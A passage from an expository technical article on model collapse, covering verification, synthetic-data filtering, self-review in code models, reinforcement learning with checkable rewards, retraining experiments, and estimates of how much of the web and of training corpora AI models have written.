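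Even a perfect verifier can be too strict. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, study a verifier that accepts every answer within a distance δ of the truth. If δ is small compared with the random variation in the model's answers, repeatedly retraining all the weights shrinks the original error geometrically. But a smaller δ leaves fewer accepted answers, and when only some of the weights are retrained, the error can rise again as δ falls. Some randomness in the answers helps, because if they hardly vary, the verifier mostly accepts answers to questions the model already answers well.

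### Filtering out synthetic data

Some developers try to remove synthetic data altogether with a detector. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, calculate what an imperfect one achieves. If a fraction α of the data is real, and the detector wrongly rejects a fraction e₁ of the real data and wrongly passes a fraction e₂ of the synthetic data, the real share afterwards is

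α(1 − e₁) / (α(1 − e₁) + (1 − α)e₂)

If 10% of the data is real (α = 10%) and a detector wrongly discards 10% of real points (e₁) and keeps 30% of synthetic ones (e₂), filtering raises the real share to 25%. But it also discards 64% of the data, which can cancel the benefit. In a Gaussian loop that keeps no old data, with batches of M points before filtering, the long-run variance of the estimated mean is 5.3σ²/M without the filter and 6.3σ²/M with it. A perfect detector would raise the variance to 10σ²/M, because it would remove all the synthetic points, which carry information from earlier real batches. The filter helps only if the developer replaces the discarded data. If each batch still has M points after imperfect filtering, the variance falls to 2.3σ²/M.

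A detector that judges by content alone also gets worse as the model improves. Bakshi and Chakraborty note that the sum of its two error rates, e₁ + e₂, is at least 1 minus the total variation distance between the real and synthetic distributions. That distance goes to zero as the two distributions become alike.

### When the model judges itself

Without an outside verifier, a model can filter its own output. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, analyse models that keep their most confident outputs. They prove error bounds under which this filter alone prevents collapse, even if all the training data after the first round is synthetic. This raises the question of where any new information could come from.

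A theorem by Bakshi and Chakraborty implies that a model filtering its own outputs gains no new information about the real distribution. The theorem applies when the new training data depend only on the original data and on chance, in a known way. Then for every estimator that uses the new data, some estimator that uses only the original data is at least as accurate, for any convex measure of error. This second estimator is the average of the first over all the synthetic datasets that the loop could have produced. Averaging removes the sampling noise and can't increase a convex error. A loop that filters outputs by the model's own confidence scores meets the condition, because those scores derive from the original data. A loop with an outside verifier doesn't, because the verifier's decisions depend on the truth.

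The two results are compatible, because preventing collapse requires only that the error stays bounded. Confidence filtering can bound the error in the Gaussian loop. If each round keeps the half of the outputs with the highest probability density, those within 0.67σ of the mean, the variance falls to 14% of its previous value each round. As with a low sampling temperature, the error of the mean stays bounded but the spread vanishes, in this case within a few rounds. Real confidence scores can also become less reliable. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) points to the long-known tendency of models trained on their own labels to become overconfident, and a score that rises whether or not the answers are right is less useful as a filter.

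Self-selection can still improve a model in ways that the theorem allows. The first fit may not have made the best use of the original data. The model can also receive new inputs. In the summary experiment, Llama-2 improved by choosing among its own summaries, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the additional news articles it summarised. The theorem also does not account for how much computation a task takes. A model may be able to check an answer that it rarely finds, for example by substituting a solution back into an equation.

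Finding the eigenvalue model's correct answers required an outside check, because the model's own confidence was not enough to pick them out. Its first answer was correct to within 1% in 20% of cases. Its 50 leading candidates included a correct one in 60% of cases, but the candidate it rated most probable was correct in only 19%.

### Code models that review their own code

Code is a natural test case, since AI systems now both write and review it. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, put four small code models through five rounds of retraining. In each round, the model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, a review rule selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those for 3,000 steps. The researchers compared three kinds of review:

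- no review, which accepted everything;
- outside checks, which required that the code compile, or that it be long enough and not too repetitive;
- self-review, which kept a quarter of 20,000 programs, either those the model found most predictable or those it rated most clearly as "good" rather than "bad".

The table shows the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt on the benchmarks HumanEval+ and MBPP+, in that order. For outside checks and self-review, it shows the version with the highest final HumanEval+ score.

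| Model | Start | No review | Outside check | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters) | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 10.4 / 5.8 |
| StarCoder2 (3 billion) | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 9.2 / 9.8 | 12.2 / 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion) | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 12.2 / 7.1 |
| Code Llama (7 billion) | 28.7 / 38.8 | 13.4 / 21.4 | 17.1 / 9.0 | 13.4 / 17.5 |

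Every model got much worse under every rule. The final scores give little support for preferring outside verification, though Song and colleagues conclude that stable retraining needs it. Self-review ended highest on HumanEval+ for three of the four models, and two models did best on MBPP+ with no review at all. At least some of these figures come from single runs, so small differences are weak evidence.

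The outside checks were also weak, because none of those in the table tested whether a program gave the right answer. For Qwen2.5-Coder in round five, the share of selected programs that ran rose from 33% to 90% with the compile check but was 32% with self-review. A program that runs can still give the wrong answer, however, and by Feng and colleagues' condition, a check that passes most wrong programs barely raises the error rate that training can tolerate.

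Song and colleagues prove that self-review has no effect if a model gives the same score to everything it is likely to write. They see signs of this in the good-or-bad rating, whose scores rose while correctness fell. The experiment can't have fully reached that extreme, because the rule always kept the top quarter. The ranking probably became less and less related to correctness instead.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

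A much stronger check is available when a program can test whether an answer is right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists correct results, passed tests and valid proofs among the signals that made reinforcement learning central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. This training is also a loop on selected outputs. As *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) describes the usual method, the model samples a group of solutions to each problem, and each solution earns 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The update then raises or lowers the probability of each solution according to

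(reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of eight solutions are correct, each correct one scores +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Wrong answers therefore contribute to training, whereas a filter would discard them. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts gets all eight wrong 92% of the time.

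The gains in accuracy are well established, but variety often falls. Researchers measure both with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. According to *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that trained models can beat their base models at pass@1 but lose to them at large k. In a made-up example with two problems, training raises the success rate on one from 50% to 90% and lowers it on the other from 1% to 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from 96% to 51%.

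*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) locates the loss in problems like the second one, which the base model solves only occasionally. The reward does not prevent this loss because, as *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, it does not depend on how a model divides its probability among correct answers. If two methods both work, always using one scores as well as alternating, so nothing restores the other once chance has made it rare. The split among correct answers therefore follows a random walk, like the one in the unselected loop.

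The variety of the starting model's answers also affects the outcome. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compares models trained on example solutions for different lengths of time before reinforcement learning. For the model trained for one pass through the examples, reinforcement learning raised pass@10 from 75% at step 50 to 82% at step 250. The model trained for 5.8 passes was already giving nearly identical answers when reinforcement learning began, and its pass@10 collapsed. Correct solutions had become rarer but had not disappeared.

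A language model gives every possible text some probability, so it could in principle produce any answer. Studies of whether this training extends the base model's abilities therefore have to count only the problems it can solve in a fixed number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that the usual method tends not to extend abilities by this standard because problems without a single correct attempt provide nothing to reinforce. It argues that ordering the training problems in a curriculum can help the model solve problems that were previously beyond this limit.

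Repeated selection can in principle do the same. In the height example, each round drew its candidates from the improved curve, and after ten rounds the average was a height that only 2% of people had originally exceeded. This works only while some spread remains, so several recent methods try to preserve it. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) classes most updates as overtraining if the goal is to raise pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts, and improves pass@k by redirecting training away from those updates. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* replaces the update rule with one that tries random changes to the model's weights and favours those that score well, and finds that the resulting models solve a broader range of problems.

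## What experiments with neural networks show

For a loop that trains on all its output without selection, the random-walk analysis makes four predictions that researchers can check on neural networks:

- The error grows in proportion to the number of generations.
- The error that each generation adds falls as 1/M.
- Separate runs of the same loop move away from the truth in different directions.
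- The error stays bounded if each generation also trains on all earlier data.

In published experiments, some models collapse and others don't. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call these results "strikingly inconsistent" in *A Theoretical Perspective*. Much of the inconsistency seems to come from how each retraining loop samples its text and how much real data it includes.

Experiments on language models usually report perplexity on real text, but the random-walk analysis predicts linear growth in the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is the average loss per token in nats. In the Gaussian loop, the loss on real data grows linearly at first, then faster once the curve has become narrow.

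### The language model in *Nature*

In the best-known experiment, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a pretrained language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on real data from wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia articles with roughly two million tokens. This lowered the model's perplexity on the test articles from 115 to 34.

To make a synthetic dataset as large as the original, the researchers cut the real articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64, using a five-way beam search. They trained a new model on this dataset, used it to generate another, and repeated the process for nine synthetic generations. Each round of training started from an existing model instead of random weights, and later generations started from the model that scored best on real validation articles. The researchers ran the loop five times with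 different random seeds, in two versions. One used no original data after the first model and trained for five epochs (passes through the data). The other added a random 10% of the original data in every generation and trained for ten epochs.

For models retrained without original data, the article reports a loss of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". These figures must be increases, since perplexity started at 34 and the axis of the accompanying graph runs from 35 to 60. Perplexity therefore reached about 54 to 62, an added loss of 0.46 to 0.60 nats compared with the model trained on real articles. With 10% original data, the graph runs from 32 to 42, so the added loss was about 0.2 nats at most. Some of that improvement may come from the longer training.

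Even the worst of these models predicted Wikipedia text much better than OPT-125m did before fine-tuning. In the preprint, Shumailov and colleagues wrote that fine-tuned models show only early signs of collapse. The text they generated could still go badly wrong. In the article's example, the generation 9 model continued a prompt about church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

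The researchers also used the first model to score what later generations wrote. The share of text that the first model rated highly probable grew, but so did the tail of passages it would hardly ever have produced. Many outputs repeated phrases, so the researchers penalized repetition to test whether it was the cause. The penalty forced the models into less likely continuations, and perplexity doubled from its original value.

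### Why this experiment does not test the random walk

The damage in the Gaussian loop comes from drawing a new random sample in every round. Standard beam search makes no random draws. The same model always continues the same block in the same way, so the five runs could differ only through chance in training. Beam search is also strongly biased towards likely text. A model trained on such text becomes too confident in likely words and predicts real text badly, however much synthetic text it is trained on.

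Other parts of the design limited the damage. Each generation's model wrote continuations of blocks of real text, so the contexts stayed realistic. Shumailov and colleagues also used real validation articles to choose the base model, and they note that collapse could be more pronounced without this step.

With 125 million parameters and two million tokens, the formula p/(2M) predicts that faithful sampling would add 31 nats of loss per generation. This is impossible in practice, since guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only about 11 nats. The formula assumes far more data than parameters, and a pretrained model has little left to learn from the new data. Sampling noise would have to act on about 220,000 effective parameters, or 0.2% of the total, to produce the measured loss of about 0.5 nats over nine generations. Without an independent estimate of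 the number of effective parameters, the formula can be made to fit almost any loss, so the size of the degradation is no evidence for or against the random walk.

### Growth over the generations

In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) ran a similar loop with GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, on the same Wikipedia articles. Besides perplexity, Zhang reports the entropy of the model's predictions on a fixed set of prompts, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If a model's confidence is justified, its entropy is about equal to its loss. The table gives entropy and loss in nats.

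| Generation | Entropy | Loss on real text | Perplexity | Entropy with 10% real data | Perplexity with 10% real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (real data only) | 3.48 | 3.43 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 3.14 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 3.91 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 4.63 | 102.5 | 1.87 | 33.3 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 5.05 | 156.4 | 2.05 | 30.8 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 5.34 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

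By generation 10, the main loop had lost 1.9 nats, three to four times as much as the loop in *Nature*. The two models are almost the same size and learned from the same articles. If the synthetic datasets were also of similar size, sampling noise should have harmed both about equally. The gap suggests that other features of the loops mattered more than sampling noise.

The schedule for introducing synthetic data is probably one factor in the results. In Zhang's main experiment, on short children's stories, the synthetic share rises by 25 percentage points per generation and reaches 100% at generation 4. If the GPT-2 loop followed the same schedule, its perplexity improved while at least half of the data was real, then roughly doubled, from 25.2 to 50.1, in the first generation with no real data.

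From then on, perplexity rises roughly linearly, by about 26 points per generation. However, the analysis predicts a straight line for the loss in nats, and that rises more and more slowly, by 0.72 between generations 4 and 6, 0.42 between 6 and 8, and 0.29 between 8 and 10. In the Gaussian loop, the growth in loss would speed up.

Biased sampling is a likely reason. The children's-story loop sampled at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9. Applied to a Gaussian, these settings leave 44% of the variance after one round and 4% after four, at any sample size. Faithful sampling with two million points would leave the variance practically unchanged over ten rounds. The GPT-2 model's entropy falls steeply and then levels off near 0.8 nats, as one would expect if its output were becoming nearly predictable.

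*Model Collapse Demystified* reports linear growth in a simpler case, two-layer networks with a fixed first layer, which amount to linear regression on fixed features. The evidence for linear growth is therefore strongest for the models closest to the theory.

*How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* reports that its experiments on image models and GPT-2 validate "the theoretical predictions", which include equal contributions from the wandering mean and the shrinking variance. Zhang's less favourable results don't contradict this, because the theory assumes faithful sampling.

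### Whether falling entropy gives a warning

Zhang's main claim is that a model's entropy falls before its performance on real data gets worse. In five runs on the children's stories, entropy fell below half its starting value at generation 4 in the median run. Perplexity passed five times its lowest value, the study's threshold for visible collapse, at generation 6. Entropy crossed its threshold first in all five runs.

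The length of the warning depends on the thresholds, however. In the GPT-2 loop, entropy fell below half in generation 4, three generations before perplexity reached five times its lowest value. But perplexity was already more than twice that value in generation 4, so watching for a doubling of perplexity would have revealed the problem just as early.

Low entropy also doesn't always mean that a model predicts poorly. With 10% real data, GPT-2's entropy was below half its starting value in generations 2 and 3, yet its perplexity never rose above 34 and ended slightly lower than it began. The real data kept the model's much narrower predictions close enough to the truth to prevent a large loss.

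Zhang also argues that a model becomes harder to repair before the damage is visible. To test this, the study further trained the models from generations 2, 4, 6 and 8 of one run on synthetic text mixed with a little real text. With 0.5% real data and 400 training steps, their perplexities were 64, 57, 92 and 124. Generation 4 recovered better than generation 2, and recovery became harder only from generation 6, when the damage was usually visible in perplexity as well. With 10% real data and 1,600 steps, all four ended between 37 and 41, so even the late models could be repaired.

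### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues claimed that models had collapsed in earlier experiments because each generation's data replaced all previous data, and that accumulating the data avoids collapse. Kazdan and colleagues tested both claims on Google's Gemma 2 models. Their real data were HelpSteer2, about 12,500 examples from Nvidia that teach a model to follow instructions. The models collapsed when each generation trained only on about 12,500 outputs of the previous model. When the data accumulated, generation t trained on about t times as many examples, including all the real ones, and the loss on real examples stayed bounded.

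The accumulating models in this comparison kept old data and also had more data to train on. When models were instead trained on a fixed-size sample from the growing pool, which separates the two effects, their loss still stayed below that of replacement. This held both for Gemma 2 and for language models pretrained on children's stories. Keeping old data therefore helps even when the training set doesn't grow, as the Gaussian calculation predicts.

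Mixing in real data can also prevent collapse, even without keeping all the earlier data. In Zhang's children's-story experiment, all five runs collapsed when the training data were fully synthetic, but none did when half of every training set was real. Zhang also proposes a rule that adjusts the synthetic share according to the model's entropy. The model trained with this rule ended at a perplexity of 11.9, with an average synthetic share of 27%. A constant share of 27% did slightly better, at 10.9, but Zhang points out that one would have to know the right share in advance.

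### A diffusion model compared with the Gaussian formula

Turgeman and Tirer provide the closest numerical comparison with the theory. They trained a diffusion model on 5,000 real photographs from CIFAR-10 and then added 5,000 images per generation, up to 45,000 at generation 9. They ran four separate loops, in which generated images made up 0%, 25%, 75% or 100% of each new batch. Training treated real and generated images alike.

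The experiments measured the Fréchet inception distance between generated and real images. This score is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two Gaussians, one fitted to features that a neural network extracts from the generated images and the other to features it extracts from the real ones. The Gaussian theory can therefore predict how the score should change.

In the loop with only real images, the score fell from 33.8 with 5,000 images to 9.7 with 45,000, which shows how much of it comes from limited data. Both values fit a constant of 6.7 plus a term proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of images. For 15,000 and 35,000 images, this formula gives 15.7 and 10.6, and the measured scores were 13.8 and 10.3. The other loops should have the same constant, with the 1/N term multiplied by the Gaussian theory's predicted growth or decline in the mean's variance. The table compares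 these predictions with the measured scores.

| Generated share of each new batch | Calculated, generation 3 | Measured, generation 3 | Calculated, generation 9 | Measured, generation 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.7 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 25% | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.7 | 13.5 |
| 75% | 32.8 | 27.0 | 26.2 | above 27 |
| 100% | 43.6 | – | 48.4 | 39.7 |

The calculated 9.7 matches by construction. The theory predicts the correct order of the loops, and its predictions are fairly close when most of the new images are real but less accurate at higher generated shares. With 75% generated images, the model improved much faster than predicted up to generation 3, then stopped improving. Turgeman and Tirer suggest that their simple training procedure or the small model may be responsible. From generation 4 on, this loop also continued training the previous model at a lower learning rate, whereas the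 others trained from scratch each generation.

With only generated images added, the score rose by 5.9 points instead of the calculated 14.6. One possible reason is that the researchers chose the best version of each model by comparing its output with 5,000 real validation images, so even this loop received some information from real images. Another is that much of a diffusion model's error on a small dataset isn't the kind of random error that adds up over generations.

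Turgeman and Tirer regard the shrinking increases towards the end of this loop as a sign that the error is bounded. Nine generations are too few to be sure, because random errors and a small repeated bias would both produce shrinking increases. Random errors would make the increases proportional to 1/t², which add up to a finite total, while a bias would make them proportional to 1/t, and their total would grow without limit. Under the random-error theory, two thirds of the nine-generation increase would come before generation 4, so the early increases would be a better test than the late ones. Each loop ran with a single seed, and differences below about 0.5 points between consecutive generations are within the noise.

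In the same experiment, if labels had made it possible to discard every generated image, the final score would have improved from 13.5 to 10.3 at a generated share of 25%. At a share of 75%, it would have improved from above 27 to 13.8, even though only 15,000 of the 45,000 images would have remained.

### Varying the sample size

The most direct test of the random walk would run the same neural-network loop at several sample sizes. With faithful sampling and enough data, four times as many samples should cut the loss per generation to a quarter. This ratio doesn't depend on the effective number of parameters, which is what makes the absolute loss hard to interpret. The experiments with OPT-125m and GPT-2 don't include such a comparison. Those with Gemma 2 and the diffusion model change both the amount of data and the way the loop treats old data at the same time.

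In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues ran this test on a simpler model, a mixture of two Gaussians. They repeatedly fitted it to between 500 and 200,000 points, for up to 2,000 generations. The distance from the original mixture grew over time. With large samples it also jumped suddenly, which the researchers attribute to the fitting algorithm, because they ran it for a fixed number of steps and at limited precision. These fitting errors became visible once sampling error was small. Neural networks probably have the same problem, since their training also stops before it finds the exact best fit. Their error may therefore stop falling in proportion to 1/M once the samples are large enough.

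*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* also tests how often a later generation beats the first in logistic regression, which is equivalent to a neural network without hidden layers. As the real sample grew from 100 to 400 points, this frequency approached the value the Gaussian theory predicts. This supports the theory for models with few parameters and plenty of data per parameter.

Kazdan and colleagues varied the amount of real data for Gemma 2 only in their single-round experiment, which mixed real and synthetic examples. The number n of real examples, entered as 1/√n, accounted for 59% of the variation in the loss, and a measure of the share of real examples accounted for 34%. Both effects were statistically significant. The random-walk theory predicts a loss proportional to 1/n, but the researchers chose 1/√n on general statistical grounds, so this result does not confirm the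 predicted rate.

### Whether separate runs go in the same direction

Repeated runs of a retraining loop drift in different directions if the errors are random and in the same direction if they are systematic. Perplexity can't distinguish the two, because models that predict real text equally badly can make different mistakes. The five runs in the *Nature* article therefore show that the degradation recurs, but not whether the models degrade in the same way each time.

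The supplement's experiment with handwritten digits gives a better indication. It used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and learns to rebuild the image from that code. It generates new images by decoding random codes. By generation 20 the images looked like a blend of all the digits, and the original network placed each generation's images closer to the centre of its code distribution than the previous generation's. Shumailov and colleagues found this consistently over several independent runs.

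The spread of a Gaussian also shrinks in almost every run, but far more slowly. With 60,000 points, the size of the standard digit dataset, a Gaussian would lose about 0.03% of its variance in 20 generations. The much faster loss in the autoencoder suggests that the same error recurs in each generation. Such networks tend to produce blurred images that average over several possibilities, and each generation would be trained on the previous one's blurred images.

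Zhang's five runs on children's stories also all lost variety. Their final entropies averaged 0.32 nats with a standard deviation of only 0.02, so the loss was systematic. The runs may still have settled on different stories, since two models can be equally repetitive about different things.

Two recent studies propose measurements that could settle such questions. Zhang feeds the same prompts to successive generations and records how far the average of the network's internal activations moves. It moved less as the models' output narrowed, just as the Gaussian's mean moves less when its spread shrinks. Song and colleagues, studying code models, find the main directions in which each generation's activations vary and compare them across generations. Both measures follow a single run, but researchers could also apply them to separate runs.

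A single run can give some evidence of whether a model's steps are mostly random if one also measures the total distance from the first model. Nine uncorrelated steps of equal length typically end about three step lengths from the start, while nine steps in the same direction end nine step lengths away. One series of saved models could be enough for a large network, because chance would largely average out across its many activations.

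### The size of the models

Most of these loops use small models, with about 125 million parameters in the *Nature* experiment and in Zhang's. The largest model is Code Llama, which has seven billion parameters and was tested by Song and colleagues. Without review, it lost 53% of its HumanEval+ score, while the three smaller models in those experiments lost 57% to 88%. However, four models from different developers are too few to establish a trend, and the one that lost the most had also started with the highest score.

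Nearly all of these experiments also follow a single line of models, each trained on its predecessor's output. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) note in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* that researchers have paid much less attention to models trained on one another's output, although the internet mixes the output of many models.

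## How today's training of large models differs from the loop

In the Gaussian loop, each model trains only on the output of the model before it, and the number of generations is unlimited. In 2026, large language models train on a mix of human writing, web text from many different models, and synthetic text that developers produce on purpose. Only a few generations of models have appeared since November 2022, when ChatGPT launched and generated pages began to fill the web.

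### How much of the web models have written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measurement, based on 5.1 million pages sampled from 71 snapshots by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the training text for language models. It estimates that 24% of pages in the latest snapshot, from August 2026, contained text that a model had written or edited.

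Detectors make mistakes, so the share of pages that a detector flags differs from the share that models wrote. If a detector catches a fraction c of generated pages and wrongly flags a fraction f of human ones, then

true share = (flagged share − f) / (c − f)

Suppose a detector flags 20% of pages, catching 72.5% of generated ones and wrongly flagging 4.5% of human ones. The true share of generated pages is then about 23%. If the detector instead catches 90% of generated pages, the true share is about 18%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction with two detectors. They estimated the rate of wrongly flagged human pages from snapshots taken before 2022, when the web held very little generated text, and the rate of caught generated pages from test collections whose origin they knew.

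The statistical model gives a range of 22.9% to 24.4%, which is probably too narrow because nobody can directly observe how many generated web pages the detectors miss. For languages other than English, the estimate relies on a single test collection of text from 2023-era models, and the main detector caught only 36% of it.

*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, counts new articles instead of all existing pages. Graphite ran three commercial detectors on 55,400 English articles. Each detector wrongly flagged less than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed less than 2% of model-written test articles on average. In early 2026, models had written most of the text in 50% of new articles, a share that had barely changed for a year. Many articles now mix human and model writing, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*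 (2026). Graphite's sample includes only pages with a publication date, which Pew Research Center found on 10% to 15% of the pages in its own study. Pew also cites an Internet Archive study that puts the model-written share of new pages at 35%.

| Pages counted | Share with AI text | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New English articles, early 2026 | 50% | Graphite |
| All pages only in English, August 2026 | 33% | Visokay and colleagues |
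| All pages with no English, August 2026 | 17% | Visokay and colleagues |
| Least-linked 90% of domains, August 2026 | 27% | Visokay and colleagues |
| Most-linked domains (about 900), August 2026 | 12% | Visokay and colleagues |
| .edu and .gov domains, August 2026 | 6% | Visokay and colleagues |

The gap between 50% and 24% exists mostly because the web still holds many older pages. If half of all new pages contain generated text, the share among all pages rises towards half. The rise should slow as the share nears half, but Visokay and colleagues found that the share on English pages grew by 6.7 percentage points a year before January 2025 and 10.8 afterwards. Pages other than articles, faster replacement of old pages, or edits to existing ones could explain the acceleration.

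### From web pages to training data

Developers discard most of what they crawl. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes a pretraining corpus that comes mostly from Common Crawl. Simple filters for length, odd characters and repetition removed 76% of the pool, and a language filter removed another 2.5%.

Such filters stop most crude machine text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined pages from Nepenthes, a tool that feeds nonsense to AI crawlers, and found that the filters behind FineWeb, a public training corpus, keep only 3% of them. One such page still reached the released corpus, after the language filter classified its text as English with 98.5% confidence.

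Text from a good language model usually has none of the defects that these filters look for, so they probably remove little of it.

Web text is also only part of a training corpus. The company Reflection trained its open model Beam on a mixture of 40% web text, 35% code and 24% science and mathematics, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). If models wrote 24% of the web text, their output would make up about 10% of the mixture. Code and scientific text may also contain generated material, and any synthetic data the developer adds on purpose would raise the share further.

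### What a new model learns from

In the loop, each model learns from its own predecessor. Developers who describe their synthetic data mostly report other sources.

Some developers have a model rewrite human text. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that most of its model's web data came from Nemotron-CC, a public collection that includes rephrased pages, question-and-answer versions of pages, and translations into English. The developers repeated the highest-quality and synthetic parts several times during training and left out the large pools of medium-quality pages. Generated text therefore displaced some human text, but much of the generated text still took its content from human pages.

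Such errors accumulate when models rewrite earlier rewrites instead of the original data. Suppose a rewriter moves every height in a dataset a tenth of the way towards 170 cm, which reduces the standard deviation from 10 cm to 9 cm. If ten generations of developers each rewrite the original data, they all get 9 cm, but if each rewrites the previous generation's output, the tenth gets 3.5 cm. Rewriting human pages therefore adds only one round of error, unless some of those pages were themselves generated by a model. This fits the pretraining experiments in which rephrased text did no harm at foreseeable scales but textbook-style text often did.

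Other developers train their models on the output of stronger ones. Microsoft trained its early Phi models on synthetic textbooks. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) notes that Phi-3 relied heavily on text from larger models and that Orca learned from answers by ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The writing style of recent models also suggests that some learn from other developers' models. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked leading models to name the developer behind a generated text. The best model was right for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35% of texts from eight other developers. The leading models usually mistook Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models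 for OpenAI's GPT. Desai and colleagues suggest that distillation from the larger laboratories' models may be the reason, but models that learn from the same web text could also sound alike.

A student model trained on a stronger model's outputs is one generation further from real data than its teacher. Training ten students on the same teacher still adds only one generation, whereas training ten models in sequence, each on the previous one's outputs, would add ten. But students of the same teacher share its errors. In the Gaussian case, if the teacher is generation 1 and each model learns from M points, the errors of any two students have a correlation of one half.

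None of these reports describes a model that learned mainly from its predecessor's unselected output. Models do learn from their own answers in reinforcement learning, but a reward determines which answers are reinforced. The evidence is most limited for the leading closed models because, as Vu and colleagues point out, developers have generally not reported what their training data contained since 2023.

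### How many generations since 2022

Very little of the web's text came from models before ChatGPT, so the models of 2022 can count as generation 1. Each further generation requires people to publish a model's output, a crawler to collect it, and a developer to train and release the next model. If this cycle takes a year, four fit between November 2022 and December 2026, and today's models are generation 5. If it takes six months, they are generation 9.

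Training a model directly on another model's answers skips the web, so one generation can follow another faster. Desai and colleagues list about ten OpenAI versions between August 2024 and November 2026. Several of these may share one pretrained model, but even if each had been trained on the previous one's answers, there would probably have been fewer than 20 generations since 2022.

A current model, Beam, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, only 13.7 trillion of them distinct. Repeating a token adds no new information about the source, so the sample size M is 13.7 trillion. The variance formula tσ²/M then gives a typical error in the mean of 0.6 millionths of σ at generation 5 and 1.2 millionths at generation 20. Earlier models trained on less data, which increases the error. But if all five generations had used 1.4 trillion tokens, like the first Llama, the error at generation 5 would be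 only 1.9 millionths of σ.

A model with many parameters loses more. Desai and colleagues list Beam at 501 billion parameters, so p/(2M) is 0.018 nats per token. The table shows the expected loss from sampling error if every generation had Beam's size and data. The last column assumes each generation discards all older data and trains on 24% generated and 76% fresh human text.

| Generation | Only the latest model's output | All data so far | 24% generated text |
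|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.027 | 0.019 |
| 9 | 0.16 | 0.028 | 0.019 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.029 | 0.019 |

Measured losses fall more slowly as data increases than p/(2M) predicts, so the comparison between columns is more reliable than the values. The number of generations matters a great deal in a purely synthetic loop but hardly at all in the mixture. Under the earlier formula for fresh real data, the variance of the mean rises at most 6% above its generation 1 value if 24% of each training set is generated, and at most 33% if half is.

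Tracing text back to its sources gives the same result. Suppose each generated document derives from one randomly chosen document in its model's training data. If 24% of every training set is generated, then 6% of documents have passed through at least two models and 1.4% through at least three. If the generated share is g, the average document has passed through g/(1 − g) models, which is about 0.3 when g is 24% and 1 when g is 50%. Today's models may be generation 5 or 9 in order of release, but the average document in their training data has passed through less than one model.

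This calculation leaves out repeated bias, which large samples can't remove. If every model generates text at a temperature of 0.9, a Gaussian's variance settles at 97% of its original value when 24% of the data is model-generated, and at 91% when half is. At a temperature of 0.7 with top-p 0.9, the figures are 85% and 64%. For a corpus of trillions of tokens, sampling settings therefore matter far more than random error.

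### Many models in one pool

Web text comes from many models, whose random errors partly cancel. Suppose K lines of models all publish into a common pool, and each new model draws its own M points from it. For large M, the variance of each fitted mean is

(σ²/M) · (1 + (t − 1)/K)

With ten lines, the variance at generation 5 is 1.4σ²/M, compared with 5σ²/M for a single line. The errors cancel only if the samples differ. If all ten developers train on the same M points, every model has the same sampling error, and the variance is tσ²/M again. Real developers are between these two cases, since many use parts of Common Crawl.

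Vu and colleagues study models that start with different knowledge. Each of K developers has a private set of real data, and all of them share a public set. In every round, the current models generate equal amounts of new data, and each developer trains on a mixture of generated data (a share α) and the original real data. A share β of that real data is private. The developers add no new human text between rounds.

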